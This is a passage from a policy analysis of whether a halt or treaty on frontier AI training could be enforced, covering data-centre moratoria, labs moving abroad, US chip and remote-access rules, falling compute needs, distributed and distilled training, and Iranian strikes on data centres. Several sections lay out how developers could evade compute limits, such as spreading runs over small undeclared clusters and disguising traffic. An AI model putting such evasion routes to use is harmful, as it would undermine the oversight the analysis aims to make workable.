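Local governments have done more by rejecting individual projects. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition ended 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Seven of the 16 were formally refused, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five. The research group Data Center Watch counted 45 stopped or delayed projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These figures overstate the lost computing power, because a developer can move a rejected project to another county.

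In July 2026, New York became the first state with a moratorium on data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses permits for up to a year for data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion, but ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) notes that the biggest data centres had not been going to New York. Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month pause that spring, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because legislators would not exempt a project in a town that had lost its mill.

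Hochul's order is meant to protect the grid and the environment, and it would be a poor way to prevent frontier training. If a site just under the limit used 40 megawatts for computing, with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 in Memphis, it would hold about 47,000 H100-equivalents and could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in two months.

A pause in Texas, home of OpenAI's Stargate site, could have had a much larger effect. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to connect to the state's grid, and halted approvals until the audit was finished (Cobler and Martinez, 2026, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*). In September he extended the pause to environmental permits (Texas Public Radio, 2026, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*). But state regulators took 35 permitting actions in the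 weeks after he ordered the moratorium, according to two campaign groups (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*).

Abbott lost his bid for re-election in November. Two weeks after the vote, the state's environmental regulator was reviewing permits again (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). It soon approved a major one for SpaceX. The pause may return. *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (Focal News, 2026) reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

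Some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives now want a national moratorium on new data centres. It would come too late for most of the sites due in 2027. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, find that builders have already started on about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the 20 leading states. Those 25 or so gigawatts are about twenty times what the chips at Colossus 2 use. A moratorium could have a much greater effect on the 62.2 gigawatts they expect in 2028, because most of that construction has not begun. Developers have also challenged moratoria in court, and Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) reported on the first cases in August.

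A national moratorium on new sites, if it survived court challenges, would leave every existing site running. It would limit how fast American training runs grew but would not end them, so a government that wants to stop frontier training has to regulate the training itself. A moratorium would also give companies a strong reason to build their next sites in other countries.

### What a pause by the United States alone would gain

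If the United States stopped its own developers, Chinese developers would eventually reach the point where the Americans had left off. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that this would take around six months, which was about how far Chinese models then lagged behind. In November 2026, American senators cited estimates of a six-to-nine-month lag, so the 2025 figure is still roughly right but may now be slightly low.

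The lag is less useful for predicting what happens next, because Chinese developers have so far had American research and models to learn from. If American development stopped, they would have to find the next improvements themselves, with perhaps a seventh of the Americans' compute, and they might well slow down.

Let G be the lag in months, T the length of the American pause, and r the speed of Chinese progress as a fraction of the speed at which the frontier was moving before. Chinese developers catch up after G ÷ r months. If the pause lasts longer than that, the world's best models at the end of it are behind where they would have been by

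G + (1 − r) × T months

The table is based on an eight-month lag and a two-year pause. It gives both the delay and the Chinese lead in months of progress at the old speed.

| Speed of Chinese progress | Chinese developers catch up after | Delay to the frontier | Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the old frontier | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Three-quarters | 11 months | 14 months | 10 months |
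| Half | 16 months | 20 months | 4 months |

If China keeps its previous pace, extending the pause beyond eight months adds to the Chinese lead without delaying the frontier further. If China slows down a lot, a long pause delays the frontier by much more than six months. The estimate by Scher and colleagues is therefore a reasonable minimum for the delay from a long pause, as long as Chinese progress doesn't speed up.

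A Chinese lead would also be less secure than it looks in the table, because the United States would still have most of the world's AI chips and could resume training at any time. But the United States would lose some of that advantage if its companies and researchers worked abroad during the pause.

### What a laboratory would need in order to leave

If the United States banned frontier training and an American laboratory continued abroad, it would need about 100,000 recent chips (250,000 H100-equivalents on the assumption used earlier) to repeat something like the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training. The chips would draw about 200 megawatts before cooling at the efficiency of the Stargate site, and the servers would cost about $4.4 billion at the prices in the Super Micro smuggling case.

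| Requirement | Where the laboratory might find it | What the United States could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 H100-equivalents | Large sites in Malaysia or the Gulf | New chips, spare parts and technical support |
| 200 megawatts, plus cooling | The same sites | Very little |
| A few hundred key researchers and many engineers | Its own employees | Americans' permission to work for it |
| Several billion dollars, and more each year | Foreign governments' investment funds | American investors, banks and customers |
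| Model weights and code | Its own copies | Permission to export them, if Congress or the president required it |
| A willing host government | A country that expects to profit from AI | Trade, military protection and future chips |

Chips are the hardest of these to replace. The campus in Johor, Malaysia, is large enough for the training run if the laboratory could displace the existing tenants. But OpenAI already had more than three times as much compute as that campus at the end of 2025. A laboratory that moved to a single foreign campus might finish one big model and then have too little compute for the research behind the next one. It would also need replacement chips within a few years, from suppliers that have to obey American export law.

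Researchers can move abroad, and the United States has no ordinary power to stop its citizens from emigrating. But it can make their new jobs illegal. In October 2022 it restricted Americans, wherever they lived, from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. A similar rule for training frontier models would deter anyone who hoped to return home, but it wouldn't bind the many foreign researchers in American laboratories.

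The home government has little legal control over the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, included an export control on the unpublished weights of some advanced models. The Commerce Department formally removed it in November 2026. The government could easily bring it back, but enforcing it against a company that already has offices and servers abroad would be much harder, because weights are easy to copy.

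Only the United States can seriously hurt a developer for leaving, by refusing it chips wherever it goes. Other governments have far less to withhold. If Britain or France banned frontier training, a laboratory could move from London or Paris to Texas and find more chips and investors there. The Netherlands could hold back ASML's machines, but that would hurt a chipmaker, not a laboratory.

So far, no leading American developer has moved its frontier training abroad to escape a rule. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, but said within days that it had no plans to leave. He was threatening to stop serving customers there, which is much easier than moving a laboratory. Governments have also tried to attract developers, as British officials did in spring 2026 when they encouraged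 Anthropic to expand in London after it had fallen out with the US Defense Department. But the United States has never seriously restricted frontier training, so the fact that American companies have stayed is weak evidence of what they would do under a ban.

### How Chinese companies trained on foreign chips

Chip restrictions give Chinese developers a reason to move, and these developers provide the best evidence on relocation. They rented restricted chips in Southeast Asia and did the computing there, without moving their headquarters or most of their staff.

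American law allowed this. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed the decision in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Moving AI development abroad was easy for one company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers from the company had flown to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending it over the internet would have taken months. The company had rented about 300 servers there. If each held eight chips, that is 2,400 chips, too few to train a frontier model but plenty to develop a useful one.

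This is a limited kind of displacement. The work moved because another country already had the chips, the power and a company willing to rent them out, and because the United States allowed it. An American laboratory trying to escape a ban at home would also need to find a company abroad willing to rent it chips and power, but the US government would oppose the move from the start.

### The American answer of November 2026

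The United States took four years to extend its chip controls to renting chips. A rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Companies applying to export certain chips to China have already had to give the bureau a list of any remote users with ties to China or several other countries since January, according to the text in the Federal Register.

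The first part of the new rule applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the score that determines whether a chip falls under export controls. An H100 scores 16,000:

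12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At the speed assumed throughout, 750 H100s would take 39 days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to complete one of 10^26. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training in any single data centre. The 300 servers in Kuala Lumpur would have been at about three times the threshold. The rule counts data centres that share resources as one, so a company can't avoid it by spreading the work across them. The rule also applies if an owner starts renting to Chinese companies after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to future exports.

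The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the exporter must do this every month. The Commerce Department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements.

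Companies reacted within days. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Owners who rent to Chinese companies are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have paused financing for projects like theirs. These second-hand reports from the first two weeks show that suppliers are frightened. They don't yet show that Chinese developers have lost much compute, and existing tenants can keep using their chips until February.

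Several gaps remain:

- **Small contracts.** A company can rent up to 750 H100s' worth of chips at each of several data centres that have no connection with one another, and use them for experiments or for running finished models.
- **Recommendation systems.** The rule exempts those used by online shops and social media companies. The same chips can train other models, so inspectors would have to check what the customer is really doing.
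- **Ownership.** Everything depends on where a company has its headquarters or parent. A Chinese founder who sets up a new company in Singapore may fall outside the data-centre rule, although that company would still have trouble importing chips.
- **Data centres in the United States.** Nanos and colleagues report that Chinese companies can legally build data centres on American soil and use them from abroad. The new rule covers exports and transfers in other countries, and a chip that never leaves the United States is neither.

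A bill from the Republican congressman Michael Lawler could close the last gap by extending export controls to remote access. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that it has passed the House. The gap also matters for a pause. If the United States licensed only American developers, a Chinese company could keep training in Virginia while its American competitors there could not. A law against large training runs would have to cover everyone who uses a data centre in the country, as well as American companies wherever they train.

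### The Gulf as a second destination

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plenty of money and energy, and their governments want an AI industry, but they lack chips and researchers. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as one of its main users. That November the Commerce Department agreed to let G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If one Blackwell chip counts as two and a half H100s, each company can buy the equivalent of about 87,500 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 33 days.

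The US government still decides how many chips reach the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including one to which both belong. American companies will also run much of the equipment there, so a US ban could apply to them directly.

The United States has less control over chips once they have arrived abroad. Epoch AI expects one site in the Emirates to reach two million H100-equivalents in 2028. If the United States banned frontier training that year and the Emirates refused to follow, whoever controlled that site could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 35 hours. American companies might withdraw their staff and stop sending spare parts, but the chips would stay useful for years. Each commercial chip export therefore makes a later ban harder to enforce unless the host country also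 agrees to it. The main limits on the Gulf's appeal are its dependence on American protection and its exposure to war, such as Iran's attacks on data centres there in 2026.

### Cutting off compute havens

A country that hosts large AI clusters while staying outside other states' rules would be a compute haven, by analogy with a tax haven. A compute haven is much harder to set up because the country has to import tens of thousands of chips and find the power to run them, while a tax haven needs little more than a favourable law and some office space.

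Countries that supply chips could respond by stopping states without approved AI rules from importing them, as Belfield proposes. Most governments would lose more from such a ban than they could gain by hosting a few relocated laboratories, because they would also want chips for their hospitals, banks and universities. They could get those chips by passing the required law.

A cutoff works best before a country has a large stock of chips. After that, the country can keep training on the chips it owns until they become obsolete, unless the suppliers find another form of pressure. A cutoff also requires all the suppliers to take part. If Huawei had chips to spare by the 2030s and the United States and China were still rivals, a country cut off by the United States could turn to China. It would have nowhere to buy chips in quantity if the two governments had agreed to stop AI development together.

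The November rule is a first, narrow attempt at this. It doesn't require Malaysia or Singapore to regulate AI in any particular way, and penalizes them only for helping China. Their governments could reasonably resent having to apply for chips that nearby American companies receive freely, and some of their companies may look for Chinese suppliers once there are any. A rule that offered chips in return for accepting limits on training would be easier to defend, but the United States could hardly demand limits that it doesn't impose on itself.

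### How China tries to keep AI at home

Withholding chips can't stop developers from leaving China, because they can find better chips elsewhere. China has instead concentrated on controlling technology and people.

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable and one aim is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the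 listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

Under the draft, a Chinese laboratory moving an unpublished model to servers in Malaysia could need a licence, while American law no longer has a specific control on exporting model weights. The draft exempts public technology, and several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the controls would mainly protect unpublished models and the know-how behind them.

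China has also restricted travel. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly took some employees' passports, and officials advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States.

The clearest test so far is Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Manus should have been easy to relocate, because it built its agents on other companies' models and had no large computing cluster to move. But its founders still travelled to China, which left the company within the Chinese government's reach. The government opened a review of the sale in January 2026, reportedly kept two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April ordered the parties to undo the deal.

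Threats like these would matter more in a Chinese pause than in an American one. A laboratory that left the United States against the government's wishes would lose its supply of chips, while one that left China might gain access to Nvidia's best chips if the United States welcomed it as a defector. China could enforce a pause on its own developers only by keeping their staff and models in the country, or by getting the United States to agree to turn them away.

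## Whether training can shrink or scatter out of reach

A laboratory that can't take its chips abroad may be able to train a model with fewer, or split the training run among sites too small for anyone to notice. Either would weaken every measure described so far, because chip controls work only while training a dangerous model takes many chips in places inspectors can find.

### How fast the need for compute is falling

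Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Researchers improve it with better model designs, training methods and data. If a new method reaches the same level with a third of the compute, a developer can cut computing costs by two-thirds, or spend the same amount and get a better model.

One way to measure the yearly gain is to pick a test score and track how the smallest training run that reaches it shrinks over time. Aaron Scher, one of the draft treaty's authors, did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level, and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average of the levels. But few models reached each level, and the results for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood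 driver of AI progress* shows how comparing models released close together can produce such large numbers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a full year would be 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

One reader of Scher's post on LessWrong objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 had reached their scores by using a great deal of compute, which made later models look efficient by comparison. When Scher left both out, the average fell to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and models that reason at length use more of their compute after training, so a model that takes little compute to train can take a lot to run. Even so, the same reader expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek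 model to fall about 13-fold by September 2026. Scher's guess for the coming year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

Other researchers fit a statistical model to the compute, ability and release date of many AI models. Using this method, Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that language models released between 2012 and 2023 showed a threefold gain per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, estimated the gain at about sixfold. These statistical models tend to assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold.

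By February 2026, Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review had risen to tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Much of that gain probably comes from better data. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses results from a contest to train a small language model quickly, and finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same.

These figures don't measure the fall in the price of AI. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of running a finished model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Neither reduces the number of operations a training run needs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both effects by looking only at open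 models and adjusting for cheaper hardware, and found a fall of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar estimates, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one figure is for running models and another is for training them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled one estimate for running models with three for training them and got about 2.5-fold a year.

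### What this does to a fixed limit

Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. To fit under the treaty's ceiling of 10^24, the compute it needs has to fall 100-fold:

- At threefold a year: log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years
- At tenfold a year: log 100 ÷ log 10 = 2 years

The table repeats this calculation for the other estimates. Its last column gives the time until sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep undeclared under the treaty, could train the same model in a year. At the speed used throughout, sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year.

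| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Time until the model takes 10^24 FLOP | Time until sixteen H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | 13 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
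| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

On every estimate except the lowest, an undeclared cluster will become able to train a model the size of early 2025's frontier models in less than six years, but the treaty is supposed to last for decades if necessary.

Governments could keep lowering the ceiling on training compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do so whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. But each reduction would bring smaller clusters under inspection, and those are the hardest to find. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every such policy may break down once training runs become too small for anyone to police. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a dangerous model needs only one consumer graphics card and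 limits on compute no longer work at all. Barnett, who also helped write the treaty, thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

### Whether limiting compute would slow the gains too

If better methods come from large experiments, a cap on compute also slows the efficiency gains that would weaken the cap. The best evidence for this is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had found that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. All the improvements they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain.

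They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. By extrapolating such results to the larger runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help more as runs get bigger: the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. They estimate that someone limited to small runs would have gained less than 100-fold.

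The conclusion extrapolates from experiments below 10^18 FLOP to training runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also points out that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

Large runs may also be needed to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a survey in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones.

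*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they have outgrown the available compute, and progress stalls. But it also notes that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their compute was growing. Under a cap on compute, they would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs, and Chinese developers short of chips have already become good at finding them.

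A treaty that capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP would probably slow gains in training efficiency without ending them. The cap is far above the scale at which researchers developed the Transformer, so they could make another discovery of that kind within the rules unless the treaty also restricted the research.

AI systems could do some of that research, even with no new chips. Tadepalli models this with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining research tasks fast enough and each chip supports more and more AI work. On the central estimates, doubling all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything below 2 would let progress slow down. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out the compute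 that experiments and training need, and how much this compute limits progress is disputed. If the limit turns out to be weak, a treaty that lets existing models keep running might not hold for long.

### Spreading one run over many sites

In ordinary training on several groups of chips, each group holds a copy of the model, works through different data and computes a correction to every weight. The groups then average their corrections before taking the next step. Fast cables inside a data centre make this quick, but the internet is far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out the delay for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, over home connections that upload 60 million bits a second:

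- 671 × 10^9 weights × 32 bits × 2 (sending and receiving) ÷ 60 × 10^6 bits per second ≈ 8 days per step
- 235,000 steps × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, lets the sites communicate much less often. Each site trains its own copy for up to 500 steps, then sends the others only the total change in its weights. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start again from the result. With 500 steps between exchanges, the communication time falls from 5,000 years to ten. Rounding each number to 4 bits instead of 32 reduces it to about 15 months, and a connection of a billion bits a second would then reduce it to less than a month.

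The copies of the model drift apart while the sites train separately, so the averaged model is somewhat worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's main limitation. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If each further eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as the same run at one site.

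In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google's Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe a later version of the method that copes better with failures. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they used it to train a model with 12 billion weights in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The run needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. If a site fails, the run loses only that site's latest contribution, so a police raid on one hidden cluster would not stop the others.

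Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Most of the compute goes into the attempts, which distant machines can make with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way with more than 800 contributing machines, and the attempts took four times as much compute as the training. This makes it harder for inspectors to recognise training by its heavy network traffic, because most of these machines are only running a model.

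### The largest scattered runs

By the end of 2025, the largest training runs distributed over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training Grok 4, the largest centralised run with a public estimate, took at least 800 times as much compute, and training GPT-6 Astra probably took even more. In 2026 a group led by Covenant AI published Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, nearly twice as many as the largest earlier model trained over the internet. The 2025 compute figures still seem to be the largest public estimates for such runs.

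Scattered training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown fivefold. At those rates, scattered runs would catch up in a little over five years. Epoch AI doubts they will, mainly because small companies and volunteers will struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

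That would be too small to produce a frontier model today, but it would still be twenty times the treaty's ceiling. Covenant AI's network, which performed 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second in late 2025, could have reached the ceiling in 13 days. Scattered training is therefore a much bigger problem for the treaty than for a government that only wants to prevent new frontier models.

Large companies may also divide training runs between sites, because one place can't always supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would still be easy to see from space.

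### Whether anyone would notice

A developer might try to train in secret on groups of sixteen H100s, each group just small enough to escape registration. If slow connections caused no loss, a run of 10^26 FLOP in one year would take about 500 groups. If the loss grows with the number of sites as described above, it would take about 2,250 groups, or 36,000 chips costing around $1.1 billion. Somebody would have to buy and install the chips and pay people to maintain them. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take only eight groups, costing about $4 million.

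A secret run at the frontier would therefore leave plenty of evidence even if no single site looked suspicious. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends looking for this evidence with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also predicts that export controls will remain relevant, which makes sense because developers who spread training across many sites still have to obtain the chips.

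Finding the smaller run would be much harder. Barnett suggests that internet providers could watch for unusual patterns of data transfer, but thinks a competent developer might disguise them. Governments could also limit the memory of undeclared clusters, because with DiLoCo each site has to hold the whole model. That would make evasion harder, though some developers already split a model's layers between sites so that machines with little memory can take part. Governments could also lower the sixteen-chip limit, but they would then have to inspect many more people who have done nothing wrong.

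### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model supplies good answers that the new model would otherwise need far more training to produce. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT itself. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency often leave out the stronger model's compute too, so part of the gain they measure comes from training that somebody else has already done.

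On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). If the accusation is right, some of the Chinese models' ability comes from computing done in American data centres, and export controls can't take that ability away. How much is disputed. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that one American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

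Distillation helps a follower more than a would-be leader because the student model learns abilities that another model already has. As Epoch AI explains, if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets others reproduce the resulting model's abilities with less compute, but it doesn't let anyone get greater abilities from the same 10^25 FLOP. Stealing a model's weights likewise lets a follower match the leader but not surpass it.

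*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with little compute would catch up more slowly if leaders kept their methods secret, but would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress was shared. A good deal has been shared so far. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

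Most estimates in the table therefore measure how fast followers catch up while leaders keep advancing. If frontier training stopped everywhere, hidden developers could still learn from the best existing models and reproduce them with less compute each year, but they would have no stronger models to learn from.

Barnett notes that a frontier model may need only a few chips to run, so whoever stole one that does AI research well could use it to develop better training methods, and might then overtake its original developer.

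## What physical attacks on data centres and fabs can and cannot do

If a rival already has its chips and refuses inspections, a government has few ways left to stop it short of force. Delaney assessed a strategy of deterring rivals through sabotage, backed by an open threat of bombing, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows bombing as a last resort. Until 2026 nobody knew how a large cloud data centre would fare in an air attack. Iran has since hit several, and one quantitative model estimates how long a much larger attack would delay AI.

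### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another strike damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war.

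The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that take over from each other if one fails. The Emirates have three, and the drones knocked out two at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated standard recovery plans, which assume that the other zones will still be working. The strikes disrupted computing, storage and database services, according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. Kahn reports that customers across the region had trouble with banking, payments, delivery apps and business software.

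AWS underestimated how long repairs would take. It first expected to restore connections within several hours, then said recovery would take "at least a day" as the damage spread, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. By 3 March it warned of a prolonged disruption (Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)), and at the end of April it said the work would take several months (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). On 15 September it said it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

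These six months don't show how long one night of drone strikes disables a data centre, because the attacks continued and a company has little reason to hurry repairs on a site that may be hit again. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

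Most of the customers recovered long before the buildings did. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that they restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. An AI developer could do the same if it kept a copy of its half-trained model elsewhere, but it would also need many spare chips, which are scarce. Amazon could easily absorb the loss, since it planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure. The regions Iran hit opened in 2019 and 2022, before the largest AI sites existed.

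RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, find out whether the sites supported enemy forces, and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Iran was probably not trying to stop AI development. The strikes are good evidence that fairly cheap weapons can disable a data centre for a long time, but they tell us much less about whether an attacker could hold back a country with hundreds of data centres.

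### What followed for the Gulf's AI projects

In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt first phase of a planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials were already reviewing the design. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the Emirates will probably spread the later phases across the country instead of building them on a single campus of 26 square kilometres. Some data centres may go underground, and officials have considered putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. The plans include air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters, which broke the story, could not find out how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

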